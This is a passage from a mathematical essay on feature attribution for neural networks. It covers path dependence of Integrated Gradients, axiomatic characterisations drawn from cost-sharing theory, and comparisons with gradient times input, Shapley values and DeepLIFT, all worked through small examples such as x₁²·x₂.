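The box matters because in a region with a hole, the shares can depend on the path even if the mixed derivative is zero throughout the region. Let s(t) be a smooth function that is 0 for t ≤ 1, rises for 1 < t < 2, and is 1 for t ≥ 2. The mixed derivative of s(x₁)·s(x₂) is zero unless both features lie between 1 and 2. If we remove that small square from the larger square with corners (0, 0) and (3, 3), the mixed derivative is zero everywhere that remains. But a path from (0, 0) to (3, 3) that passes below the hole attributes the total change to x₂, while a path above the hole attributes it to x₁.

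### Detours and loops

On any monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the shares for x₁²·x₂ lie between 0 and 1, because increasing either feature never lowers the output. Paths that double back have no such limit. Consider one counterclockwise loop around the unit square:

1. From (0, 0) to (1, 0), the output stays at 0.
2. From (1, 0) to (1, 1), the output rises by 1 while x₂ moves, so x₂ gains 1.
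3. From (1, 1) to (0, 1), the output falls by 1 while x₁ moves, so x₁ loses 1.
4. From (0, 1) to (0, 0), the output stays at 0.

The loop leaves the total unchanged but transfers 1 from x₁'s share to x₂'s. If the path then goes to (1, 1) by moving x₁ first, it adds 0 to x₁'s share and 1 to x₂'s, so the final shares are (−1, 2). After k loops, they are (−k, 1 + k). Clockwise loops transfer credit the other way, and smaller loops transfer fractions. A suitable path can therefore produce any two shares that sum to 1.

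Lundstrom and colleagues use looping paths as counterexamples to claims about which methods satisfy the axioms. They also show that, for x₁·x₂, the average shares over looping paths can fail to be finite. Suppose a path makes 2ᵏ clockwise loops with probability 1/2ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each loop transfers 1 from x₂ to x₁, so each value of k adds 1 to the average share of x₁ and subtracts 1 from that of x₂. The averages diverge, although the shares on every path sum to the correct total.

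Paths that double back can also arise in practice. As an input moves along a straight line, a hidden layer's activations follow their own path, and a neuron's activation can rise and then fall. Conductance, which attributes the output to hidden neurons, is a path method along this second path. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that the path need not be monotone, so a neuron can get a nonzero share even if its activation is the same at both ends. For example, if the output is the product of two neurons' activations, and these go from (0, 0) to (0, 1) to (1, 1) to (1, 0), the neurons' shares are 1 and −1. The second neuron's activation and the output both start and end at 0.

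### Fields that are not gradients

The total is path-independent only because the vectors being integrated are the gradient of a function. Some methods alter the backward pass, the computation that carries derivatives from the output back to the input. The resulting vectors may not be the gradient of any function, and then even the total can depend on the path.

A smooth field G = (G₁, …, Gₙ) on a box is a gradient exactly when ∂Gᵢ/∂xⱼ = ∂Gⱼ/∂xᵢ for every pair of coordinates. *Backpropagation as Physical Relaxation* (2026) applies this test to the dynamics of a feed-forward network. Each layer affects the next but is not affected by it, so the derivatives don't match and the dynamics are not the gradient of any function.

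Suppose a program computes x₁·x₁·x₂ but treats the first x₁ as a constant in the backward pass, as PyTorch's detach operation allows. The backward pass then returns G = (x₁x₂, x₁²) instead of the gradient (2x₁x₂, x₁²). G fails the test because ∂G₁/∂x₂ is x₁ and ∂G₂/∂x₁ is 2x₁. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the total is 1 if x₁ moves first, 1/2 if x₂ moves first and 2/3 on the straight line. Taking more points along the straight line would not bring the total closer to 1.

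Similar fields occur in training, where the coordinates are a network's weights instead of its inputs. The neurons of a spiking network fire only when they cross a threshold, so their output has no useful derivative, and programmers substitute the slope of a smooth curve. Gygax and Zenke (2024), in *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks*, show that for a single neuron this substitute can be the true derivative of a noisy neuron's average output. In a network with several layers, the resulting surrogate gradient is generally not the gradient of any loss. They found that its integral around a closed circle was nonzero, which is impossible for a true gradient.

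Combining true gradients can also make the total depend on the path. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) studies a rule that adds a second task's gradient only where it is similar to the main task's gradient. In the paper's counterexample, one route from (0, 0) to (2, 2) crosses a square where the rule adds the second gradient and the other route avoids it, so the two totals differ.

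Guided backpropagation, an older method for explaining image classifiers, passes a signal back through a ReLU only if the ReLU is active and the signal is positive. Sundararajan and colleagues criticise it because, like the plain gradient, it can assign zero attribution to a feature that changed the output. Even when it is integrated along a path, the resulting attributions need not be complete.

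With one hidden layer of ReLUs, guided backpropagation computes the gradient of the network that remains after removing the hidden units with negative output weights. The total is then path-independent but can differ from the change in the original network's output. For ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), the computed vector is (1, 0) for positive inputs. The total between (0, 0) and (1, 1) is therefore 1 on any path through positive inputs, although the output is 0 at both endpoints.

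With two hidden layers, the total can depend on the path. Let h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂) and

F = ReLU(h₁) + 2·ReLU(h₂ − h₁)

For positive inputs, the gradient is (1, 0) where x₁ is larger and (−1, 2) where x₂ is larger. Guided backpropagation blocks the negative signal, so it returns (0, 2) there instead. Integrating its output from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives a total of 1 if x₁ moves first and 2 if x₂ moves first. This output can't be the gradient of any continuous function, because increasing both features together would have to raise the function at rate 1 just below the diagonal and at rate 2 just above it.

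The actual change in output is 1, so the completeness residual is zero on the route that moves x₁ first. A user who checked only that route would not detect the altered backward pass.

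## The axioms that single out path methods and the straight line

In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy a short list of axioms, and that the straight line, which IG uses, is the only path that also treats symmetric features equally. Both claims are false as stated. A version of the first holds with an added condition on the signs of the shares, and a version of the second holds with an added condition on changes of unit.

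### Friedman's theorem on cost sharing

The first claim rests on a theorem from economics. A cost-sharing method takes a cost function and the quantity demanded of each good, and charges each good part of the total cost. In the theorem's setting, the cost never falls when a demand rises, no charge is negative, and the baseline is zero demand for every good.

Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proved that in this setting a method satisfies completeness, additivity and the dummy axiom exactly when it is an ensemble of monotone path methods, meaning an average of such methods over a probability distribution of paths. The distribution can depend on the demands but not on the cost function, and it can cover infinitely many paths, as Friedman notes in an earlier working paper.

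Additivity means that the shares for F + G are the shares for F plus the shares for G. It is generally weaker than linearity because it doesn't cover multiples such as 0.7·F, but the two are equivalent in this setting. Ten copies of 0.7·F equal seven copies of F, so by additivity the shares for 0.7·F are 0.7 times the shares for F. The same argument works for every rational multiple. An irrational multiple lies between rational multiples arbitrarily close to it, and because shares must be non-negative, its shares lie between theirs.

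Three standard methods show how much freedom the theorem leaves. The Aumann–Shapley method is IG with a zero baseline. The Shapley–Shubik method averages the routes that bring in one good at a time, over all orders. Serial cost sharing raises all quantities at the same speed and stops each one when it reaches its demand. For x₁²·x₂ with input (1, 2), the output rises from 0 to 2, and the methods divide this as follows:

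| Method | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Aumann–Shapley (IG) | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 1 | 1 |
| Serial cost sharing | 2/3 | 4/3 |

All three satisfy the axioms, yet they disagree about which feature matters more.

### Why the theorem does not carry over to networks

Sundararajan and colleagues applied the theorem to deep networks, stating that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy implementation invariance, the dummy axiom, linearity and completeness. Taken literally, this claim excludes averages of path methods, such as the Shapley–Shubik method, which satisfy the same axioms. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, restated the claim to include averages but still assumed that a theorem about costs holds for networks.

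Lundstrom and colleagues compared the two settings and found that Friedman's premises don't hold for networks:

1. A network's baseline need not be zero, and the input can lie below it in some coordinates. This difference is harmless, because for any one baseline and input we can measure each coordinate by its distance from the baseline.
2. A network's output can fall when a feature rises.
3. Attributions can be negative, and often they have to be. For x₁ − x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), linearity, completeness and the dummy axiom force the shares to be 1 and −1.

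The third difference causes the problem, because the axioms admit path methods whose paths double back if negative shares are allowed without restriction. The looping path of the previous section gives shares of −1 and 2 for x₁²·x₂, although the function never decreases as either input increases from 0 to 1. Neither share could be negative on a monotone path, so no average over monotone paths can produce these numbers. The looping path method still satisfies all four axioms, as every path method does.

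Adding looping paths to the theorem is not enough either. Let D be the mixed derivative ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂ at the midpoint (1/2, 1/2), and define a new method for this baseline and input by adding D to x₁'s IG share and subtracting it from x₂'s. The total is unchanged. D is linear in F, and it is zero if F does not depend on one of the features, so this method also satisfies the four axioms. For x₁²·x₂, D is 1 and the shares are 5/3 and −2/3.

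This method can't be obtained by averaging over paths of finite average length. The function sin(n(x₁ − 1/2))·sin(n(x₂ − 1/2))/n has partial derivatives between −1 and 1, so a feature's share on any path is at most the length of the path. But its mixed derivative at the midpoint is n, which grows without limit as n increases. The four axioms therefore allow attributions that don't come from integrating along paths.

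### Non-decreasing positivity

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that no share may be negative if F never decreases along any monotone path from baseline to input. Intuitively, a feature should not be blamed for lowering the output if moving it towards its input value never does so. The axiom restores Friedman's non-negative shares for functions that behave like costs and allows negative shares for other functions.

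By the corrected theorem for analytic models, an attribution method satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and non-decreasing positivity if and only if it is an ensemble of monotone path methods. The distribution of paths can depend on the baseline and the input, but not on the model.

Functions that decrease need no separate theorem. For example, G = x₁²·x₂ − x₁ has derivative 2x₁x₂ − 1 with respect to x₁, which is negative over part of the square between (0, 0) and (1, 1). Adding x₁ gives x₁²·x₂, which never decreases there, so Friedman's theorem applies to the sum. The added term depends only on x₁, so its shares are 1 and 0. By linearity, the shares for G are those for x₁²·x₂ minus (1, 0). For IG, this gives −1/3 and 1/3.

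The same trick works for any analytic model. Its slopes are bounded on a bounded box, so adding a steep enough linear function makes the model non-decreasing, and the axioms fix the shares of that linear function.

The four axioms of the corrected theorem also guarantee sensitivity(a), which concerns inputs that differ from the baseline in only one feature. Completeness implies sensitivity(a) on monotone paths, but Lundstrom and colleagues pointed out in their correction of the 2017 paper that it doesn't on all paths. The implication still holds when attributions are averaged over monotone paths, because the feature that differs receives the whole change in output on each path.

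For networks with ReLUs, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restate another theorem from the 2022 paper. If a method satisfies the axioms, is defined for a given ReLU network, and almost every path in its distribution spends no time on the network's kinks, then the method divides the network's output using the same distribution of paths as for smooth models. The theorem does not cover the diagonal of max(x₁, x₂), where the shares are not determined.

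The economics paper *Cost sharing* extends the Aumann–Shapley method to nondifferentiable costs that are convex or piecewise linear. It proves that only this extension satisfies the paper's five axioms on piecewise linear costs. ReLU networks are also piecewise linear, but their outputs can decrease as inputs increase, so the result doesn't directly apply to them.

### Symmetry does not force a straight line

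The 2017 paper's second claim was that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Symmetry here means that interchangeable features with the same start and end values get equal attributions.

The axiom rules out, for example, the curved path (t, t²) for the function x₁·x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1). On this path, the share of x₁ is the integral of t², which is 1/3, and the share of x₂ is the integral of t·2t, which is 2/3. The two features play the same role in the function, but x₂ gets more because it lags behind and increases while x₁ is already large.

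Lerma and Lucas prove the general result for smooth, strictly monotone paths. Two features with equal starting values and equal ending values get equal shares for every function symmetric in them exactly when they stay equal throughout the path. If they separate during some interval, Lerma and Lucas build a symmetric function that behaves like a product during that interval and is constant before and after it. The lagging feature then gets more than half of the change, as in the example.

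The symmetry axiom only restricts how the path treats features that have the same baseline value and the same input value. With baseline (0, 0, 0) and input (1, 1, 2), the path (t, t, 2t²) satisfies the axiom because the first two features stay equal, even though the third lags behind them and makes the path curved. If no two features share both values, the axiom places no restriction on the path.

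Lerma and Lucas give an explicit rule for two features. It adds a bend to each coordinate of the straight line, of size

t(t − 1)·((x₁′ − x₂′)² + (x₁ − x₂)²)

with a sign that depends on the coordinate's direction of travel. The bend vanishes when the features have equal endpoints, as symmetry requires. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1/2) the path is ((3t + t²)/4, (t + t²)/4), and for x₁²·x₂ it gives shares of about 0.314 and 0.186 instead of IG's 0.333 and 0.167.

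The sign is meant to keep the paths monotone, but it doesn't always do so. Between (0, 0) and (1, 3), the rule gives x₁ the value 4t² − 3t, which falls below zero before it rises to 1. The claim that even monotonicity cannot save the uniqueness result is still correct, because Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a second rule that is monotone for all endpoints in the unit square. It moves each feature as

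xᵢ′ + (xᵢ − xᵢ′)·t^((xᵢ − xᵢ′)²)

so features with equal displacements move at the same pace, and those with smaller displacements cover more of their distance early on.

Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line without some justification for another path. Serial cost sharing is a less artificial case. Its path treats features with equal demands identically, but from (0, 0) to (1, 2) it follows the diagonal to (1, 1) and then increases only the second coordinate. Economists have their own reasons to use it, so symmetry still leaves a real choice between paths.

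Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also tried a stronger version of the axiom that covers features with different values. Under this version, if F is symmetric in two features, then swapping their values in both the baseline and the input must swap their shares. This still doesn't single out IG, because a method can use non-straight paths that mirror each other. For example, a method can move x₁ first on the path from (1, 0) to (2, 1), move x₂ first on the path from (0, 1) to (1, 2), and use straight lines for all other pairs of endpoints. This method satisfies the stronger axiom but is not IG.

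Janzing and colleagues point out that Shapley values, which average attributions over paths, preserve symmetry but differ from IG. Symmetry therefore cannot select IG from the ensembles of paths in Friedman's theorem, even where it would force a single path to be straight.

### Four sets of axioms that do select IG

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that each of the following sets of axioms leaves only IG:

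| Methods considered | Axioms |
|---|---|
| Monotone path methods | Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance |
| All attribution methods | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| All attribution methods, analytic models | Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
| All attribution methods, analytic models | A rule for monomials, continuity of Taylor approximations |

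The first set of axioms assumes a monotone path method but derives the straight line, and the other three sets don't assume a path. Sarpong and Commey's claim that each characterisation fixes the class of methods and the path in advance is therefore too strong.

#### Affine scale invariance

This axiom concerns changes of unit. Let T replace one feature xᵢ by c·xᵢ + d, where c is not zero, and leave the other features alone. The shares must stay the same when T is applied to the baseline and the input and the model is adjusted to undo it:

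A(x, x′, F) = A(T(x), T(x′), F∘T⁻¹)

For example, if a model takes temperature in Fahrenheit, converting the data to Celsius and adding a step to the model that converts it back should not change the attribution. We can convert the features one at a time, so the axiom also covers separate unit changes for all of them.

The proof that this axiom and symmetry together force a straight line takes three steps. Suppose first that every feature differs from its baseline.

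1. Choose units in which every feature runs from 0 to 1.
2. All features now have equal endpoints, so by symmetry they must move together along the diagonal.
3. Converting back to the original units turns the diagonal into the straight line from x′ to x.

A feature that equals its baseline stays fixed on any monotone path, so it causes no difficulty.

Measuring x₂ in units twice as large turns the function x₁²·x₂ with input (1, 2) into 2x₁²·x₂ with input (1, 1). IG assigns 4/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂ in both cases. Serial cost sharing assigns 2/3 and 4/3 before the change and 4/3 and 2/3 after it, so its attributions depend on the units.

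Affine scale invariance requires all paths to be stretched copies of one path between (0, …, 0) and (1, …, 1), but that path doesn't have to be straight. It could move x₁ first or follow (t, t²), so symmetry is also needed to exclude these paths.

#### Proportionality

Suppose the baseline is zero and the model depends only on the sum of its features, so that F(x) = G(x₁ + … + xₙ). Proportionality then requires each feature's share Aᵢ to equal c·xᵢ, with the same constant c for every feature.

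For (x₁ + x₂)³ with input (2, 1), the output rises from 0 to 27. Proportionality requires attributing 18 to x₁ and 9 to x₂, as IG does. The Shapley value attributes 17 and 10, so it violates the axiom.

Affine scale invariance extends the rule to weighted sums, and linearity extends it to combinations of functions of weighted sums. This is already enough to divide x₁²·x₂, because

x₁²·x₂ = [(2x₁ + x₂)³ − 2(x₁ + x₂)³ − 6x₁³ + x₂³]/6

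At the input (1, 1), the first cube is 27. Its terms 2x₁ and x₂ are 2 and 1, so x₁ receives 18 and x₂ receives 9. The second term, 2(x₁ + x₂)³, is 16, and each feature receives 8. The last two cubes each depend on one feature, which receives the full value. The shares are therefore (18 − 8 − 6)/6 = 2/3 for x₁ and (9 − 8 + 1)/6 = 1/3 for x₂.

The underlying result again comes from economics. Eric Friedman and Hervé Moulin proved in *Three methods to share joint costs or surplus* (1999) that the Aumann–Shapley method is the only additive method that satisfies the dummy axiom, scale invariance and average cost pricing for interchangeable goods. Sundararajan and Najmi applied a result of this kind to machine learning in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2020), but Lundstrom and colleagues objected that the two had overlooked the same differences between cost functions and neural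 networks. The 2025 proof adds non-decreasing positivity, then uses linear functions to extend the result to models that decrease, as in the example of x₁²·x₂ − x₁.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more natural for costs than for models. If a return depends only on the total amount invested, paying investors in proportion to their investments is reasonable. A model that uses only the sum of several pixel intensities is similar. But a network rarely depends only on such a sum, and the axiom affects other functions when combined with linearity and changes of unit. Someone who accepts the axiom for sums might still be surprised by what it implies for x₁²·x₂.

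The 1999 paper also shows that IG violates demand monotonicity, which requires that a good's charge not fall when its demand rises. Demand monotonicity and scale invariance together select the random-order methods, which average over orders of arrival, and IG is not one of them. For min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and x₂ = 1, IG gives x₁ a share of 0.9 when x₁ = 0.9 but 0 when x₁ = 1.1, even though the function never decreases in x₁.

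#### Symmetric monotonicity

The third set compares rates. Divide a feature's share by its displacement to get its attribution per unit. Symmetric monotonicity has two parts:

- If features i and j both differ from their baselines, and ∂F/∂xᵢ ≤ ∂G/∂xⱼ everywhere in the box between baseline and input, then Aᵢ(F)/(xᵢ − xᵢ′) ≤ Aⱼ(G)/(xⱼ − xⱼ′).
- If a feature equals its baseline, its share is zero.

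The axiom is strong because both the features and the models being compared can differ. Plain monotonicity compares only the same feature in two models. Every monotone path method satisfies that weaker version, because raising a derivative along the path can only raise the corresponding attribution per unit.

If the two derivatives are equal everywhere, the inequality holds in both directions, so the attributions per unit must be equal. This determines the shares for x₁²·x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1) without any path:

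1. The derivative of x₁²·x₂ with respect to x₁ is 2x₁x₂. This is also the derivative of x₁·x₂² with respect to x₂, so these two shares are equal.
2. The derivative of x₁·x₂² with respect to x₁ is x₂², which is also the derivative of x₂³/3 with respect to x₂. That function depends on x₂ alone, so its whole change of 1/3 goes to x₂. The share of x₁ in x₁·x₂² is therefore 1/3.
3. By completeness, the share of x₂ in x₁·x₂² is 2/3, and by the first step the share of x₁ in x₁²·x₂ is 2/3 too.

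Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use this kind of induction to prove the result for all monomials, then approximate a general model's derivatives with polynomials. Their proof adapts one that the economist H. Peyton Young gave for cost allocation in 1985. For networks with ReLUs, they either add the non-decreasing positivity axiom or state the comparison using small finite steps instead of derivatives.

The axiom assumes that only a feature's derivative and displacement matter, not which feature it is. The route that moves x₁ first violates this assumption, since it gives x₁ nothing for x₁²·x₂ but gives x₂ the whole change for x₁·x₂². Users with no reason to order the features will probably accept the assumption, but it is less convincing if some features precede others in time or cause them.

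#### Monomials

The last set starts from the answer for simple functions. A monomial is a product of powers of the displacements,

M(x) = (x₁ − x₁′)^m₁ · … · (xₙ − xₙ′)^mₙ

and the rule gives feature i the fraction mᵢ/(m₁ + … + mₙ) of M(x). IG follows this rule because of the product rule for derivatives. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), write x₁²·x₂ as x₁·x₁·x₂. On the straight line each of the three factors equals t, so the derivative of the product has three terms, one for each factor, and each term is t². Two of the terms belong to x₁ and one to x₂, which gives 2/3 and 1/3. In general there are m₁ + … + mₙ factors that all grow in proportion to t, and each contributes the same amount.

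Lundstrom and Razaviyayn illustrate the rule with (x₁ − x₁′)¹⁰⁰·(x₂ − x₂′), where both displacements are 2. IG attributes 100/101 of the total to x₁, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. They consider the equal split naive given the function's structure. That judgement depends on whether values between the endpoints are meaningful. If each feature can only be 0 or 1, then x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ and x₁·x₂ are the same function on every possible input, and the exponent reflects only a choice about how to extend that function to fractions.

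To extend the result from monomials to other models, the characterisation adds a continuity axiom. If Tₗ is the Taylor approximation of F around the baseline up to order l, then the shares for Tₗ must approach the shares for F as l grows. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn require this for every analytic function, but IG doesn't always satisfy it, because the Taylor series can diverge at the input. For F(x) = 1/(1 + x²) with baseline 0 and input 2, the output falls by 4/5, so by completeness the share for F is −4/5. The Taylor approximations at 2 are the partial sums of 1 − 4 + 16 − 64 + …, which alternate in sign and grow in size, so by completeness their shares diverge too.

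The problem affects ordinary networks, since the Taylor series of the sigmoid around 0 converges only for arguments between −π and π. The characterisation therefore has to be restricted to models whose Taylor series, and the derivatives of those series, converge all the way from the baseline to the input. The characterisation by symmetric monotonicity avoids this problem, because polynomials other than Taylor approximations can approximate a continuous function over the whole box.

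### Changing the axes of a hidden layer

Researchers also use IG between the layers of a network to measure how strongly each feature in one layer affects each feature in the next. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a LessWrong post, argues that IG is the only method that satisfies five axioms for such attributions, though it notes that people disagree about which axioms to adopt. The post calls for attributions that behave sensibly when the axes change, because a hidden layer's neurons need not be the natural axes for describing its activation vector. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) cite the uniqueness result in *The Local Interaction Basis* as their reason for choosing IG.

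The post adds one axiom, consistency under coordinate transformations, to implementation invariance, completeness, the dummy axiom and linearity. In an orthonormal basis whose first axis points along the activation vector, measured from the baseline, only the first component differs from the baseline. The axiom requires that component to receive the whole attribution and every other component to receive zero.

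The argument begins with Friedman's theorem, which the post applies without non-decreasing positivity, so it has the same gap as the 2017 claim. The second step uses the test function F = y₁·exp(−k·r²), where y₁ is the position along the activation vector, r is the distance from the straight line, and k is positive. F changes by the length L of the vector, since r is zero at both ends. The share of y₁ is the integral of exp(−k·r²) with respect to y₁, which equals L on the straight line and is smaller on any monotone path that leaves it. By completeness, some other direction then gets a positive share, which violates the axiom. An average over several paths also fails unless all of them are straight, because no path can give y₁ more than L to offset the loss.

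The word "monotone" hides an assumption here. On the path that moves x₁ first, the running example gives the following shares in the original and the rotated axes:

| Axes | First share | Second share |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Along the diagonal and at right angles to it | 7/6 | −1/6 |

The second row violates the axiom because the coordinate perpendicular to the diagonal is zero at both ends yet receives a nonzero share. These numbers come from describing the same curve in new axes. If we instead apply the rule "move the first coordinate first" in the rotated axes, only the first coordinate has to change, so the path is the diagonal and the shares are 1 and 0, as the axiom requires. Under this reading, the axiom does not distinguish between monotone path methods. They all satisfy it, because a coordinate that starts and ends at the same value cannot move along a monotone path.

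The argument must therefore also assume that a method uses the same curve whichever orthonormal axes describe the layer. The test function is then unnecessary, because the curve must be monotone in the basis aligned with the activation vector, and only the straight line meets that condition.

Affine scale invariance covers stretching and shifting features individually, whereas the post's axiom covers rotations, which mix features. Affine scale invariance also requires each feature's attribution to stay the same, while the post's axiom only fixes the attributions in the one aligned basis. IG satisfies both axioms because all these transformations map straight lines to straight lines.

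Which axiom is more persuasive depends on the features. Ages and incomes have arbitrary units, but a rotation that mixes them has no obvious meaning. In a hidden layer, combinations of neurons can be as meaningful as single neurons. Even there, the neurons' axes aren't always arbitrary, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately.

The axiom also creates a problem, raised in the discussion under the post. If any orthonormal basis is allowed, the direction that explains a single activation vector is always the vector itself. Each input would then have its own "feature", and a user would learn nothing about what inputs have in common. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore choose one basis for the whole dataset and combine attributions across inputs by root mean square, so that positive and negative values don't cancel. Apollo Research acknowledges that the combined values no longer satisfy completeness.

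## Completeness in gradient times input, Shapley values, DeepLIFT and relevance propagation

Several widely used explanation methods don't integrate a gradient, and their scores don't always sum to the change in output. Gradient times input is complete for ReLU networks without biases, but its scores for x₁²·x₂ sum to 3 when the output rises by 1. Shapley values are complete because they average over paths. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation divide the output one layer at a time, so their totals depend on the rule for each layer and how it treats biases.

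### Gradient times input and Euler's theorem

Gradient times input multiplies each feature's value by the partial derivative at the input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) explains the multiplication with a linear model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, x₁ and x₂, as 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into x₂. But if someone has put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂, the products are $105,000 and $10,000. These sum to the predicted capital, and most of it comes from x₁.

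For nonlinear models, the sum depends on how the output scales. A function is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its inputs by any positive number t multiplies its output by tᵏ:

F(tx) = tᵏ·F(x)

The function x₁²·x₂ has degree 3, because (tx₁)²·(tx₂) = t³·x₁²·x₂. Differentiating both sides of the definition with respect to t and setting t = 1 gives Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions:

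Σᵢ xᵢ·(∂F/∂xᵢ)(x) = k·F(x)

The left side is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores. At (1, 1), the scores for x₁²·x₂ are 2 and 1, which sum to 3 times the output.

With a zero baseline, IG equals these scores divided by k. The partial derivatives of F have degree k − 1, so at the point tx on the straight line they are tᵏ⁻¹ times their values at x. Integrating tᵏ⁻¹ from 0 to 1 gives the factor 1/k. Dividing (2, 1) by 3 gives the IG shares, (2/3, 1/3).

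This relation no longer holds when a model mixes terms of different degrees. For x₁²·x₂ + x₁ at (1, 1), gradient times input gives (3, 1) and IG gives (5/3, 1/3). The ratio between the two features' scores is 3 to 1 for gradient times input and 5 to 1 for IG, so multiplying by a constant would not make them agree.

### ReLU networks with and without biases

A ReLU network F without biases is positively homogeneous of degree 1. Multiplying the input by t > 0 multiplies the first layer's weighted sums by t, and ReLU(tz) = t·ReLU(z), so the factor carries through every layer to the output. By Euler's theorem, gradient times input therefore sums to F(x) wherever the gradient exists. Since F(0) = 0, this sum equals the change in output from a zero baseline, so the method is complete at those points.

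The individual scores also equal the IG shares, because k = 1. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021) reach the same result in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* by noting that the gradient of such a network is constant on the line from 0 to x, except at 0. Computing IG with 100 points on this line would therefore give the same gradient 100 times. They see this as a reason not to integrate from exactly zero, since a single gradient of a deep network can be noisy. In their experiments, they average over five random starting points near the origin.

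Gradient times input can also be complete for nonlinear models, although Sarpong and Commey list it as complete only for linear ones. For example, the scores for the nonlinear function ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1) are 2 and −1, which sum to its output of 1.

However, completeness can fail with a nonzero baseline. For ReLU(x) with baseline −1 and input 1, the output rises by 1, but the displacement times the gradient at the input is 2.

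Biases also break completeness for gradient times input. Near almost every input, a ReLU network with biases is a linear function plus a constant, and gradient times input leaves out the constant. For ReLU(x − 1) at x = 2, the score is 2 but the output is 1. The score also jumps from 0 to about 1 as x passes 1, although the output barely changes.

Euler's theorem shows where the missing constant comes from. Multiply every bias by an extra input s, which normally equals 1. The network is now homogeneous of degree 1 in x and s together, so at s = 1

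F(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ·∂F/∂xᵢ + ∂F/∂s

The last term is the sum of all biases, each multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to that bias. FullGrad, a method in Sarpong and Commey's survey, adds such bias terms to gradient times input, so the total equals F(x). But this total includes F(0), and crediting a constant model's output to its features would violate the dummy axiom.

### Shapley values as an average over paths

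To compute Shapley values, start with every feature at its baseline value and switch the features to their input values one at a time. The change in output when feature i switches is its marginal contribution, and its Shapley value is the average marginal contribution over all orders of switching. With n features, this is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!]·[F(S and i switched) − F(S switched)]

where S runs over all sets of features that exclude i. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, the features before i are exactly those in S.

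Each order corresponds to an axis-parallel path. While feature i moves, the other features stay fixed, so its share on that path is the integral of ∂F/∂xᵢ over xᵢ. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this integral equals the output after the switch minus the output before it, which is the marginal contribution. The Shapley value of feature i is therefore its average share over the n! axis-parallel paths. For x₁²·x₂, the two paths give (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2), while IG gives (2/3, 1/3).

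IG and Shapley values disagree because IG depends on the function between the corners of the box, while Shapley values use only the outputs at the corners, where each feature has either its baseline value or its input value. At the corners of the unit square, x₁²·x₂ and x₁·x₂ are equal, so both have Shapley values (1/2, 1/2). IG gives the same attributions for x₁·x₂. More generally, the two methods agree on every function that is a sum of products in which no displacement has a power above 1, because both divide each such product equally among its features.

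For min(x₁, x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 3), where IG credits only x₁, the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. They also have practical objections to using Shapley values for deep networks. For an image with 10,000 pixels, adding the pixels in even one order takes 10,000 evaluations of the network, while IG needs 20 to 300 gradients. Many of those evaluations also use images that are part photograph and part baseline, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

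Shapley values have an advantage for models with jumps because their completeness doesn't require derivatives. As features switch from x′ to x one at a time, in any order, the changes in output sum to F(x) − F(x′), because every intermediate output is added once and subtracted once. For a decision tree that returns 1 when x₁ and x₂ both exceed 1/2 and 0 otherwise, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), Shapley values give each feature 1/2, while IG gives both zero.

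The same cancellation makes the total a poor check on sampled Shapley values. Programs often average over a few hundred random orders instead of all n! orders. The shares sum to the correct total after even one order, however inaccurate they are. With IG, an incorrect total can be a sign that the program used too few integration points.

Occlusion replaces one feature at a time with its baseline value and records how far the output falls. This drop is the feature's marginal contribution when it is added last. For x₁²·x₂, removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the scores are (1, 1) and sum to 2.

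#### Absent features without a fixed baseline

Other versions of the Shapley value use the data to define an absent feature. One draws the absent features from their joint distribution, independently of the features that are present. It averages the baseline method over many baselines, so the shares sum to F(x) minus the average output.

Another version uses the average output among data points that share the present features' values. The attributions have the same total, but Janzing and colleagues show that this version can violate the dummy axiom. For example, if F = x₁ and the features x₁ and x₂ are always equal, with values 0 and 1 equally likely, the output at (1, 1) is 1/2 above average. Knowing either feature is enough to predict the output, so each gets a share of 1/4, although F never uses x₂. Drawing the absent feature independently gives 1/2 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

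Janzing and colleagues conclude that the independent version is the correct way to explain a model. Sarpong and Commey also report the objection by Aas, Jullum and Løland that independent draws evaluate the model on combinations that never occur in the data. In this example, those combinations would be (0, 1) and (1, 0).

### DeepLIFT: conserving a difference

DeepLIFT runs the network on both the baseline and the input and records how much each neuron's activation differs between the two runs. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) requires the contributions to each neuron to sum to that neuron's difference. At the output, this requirement is completeness, as noted in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP.

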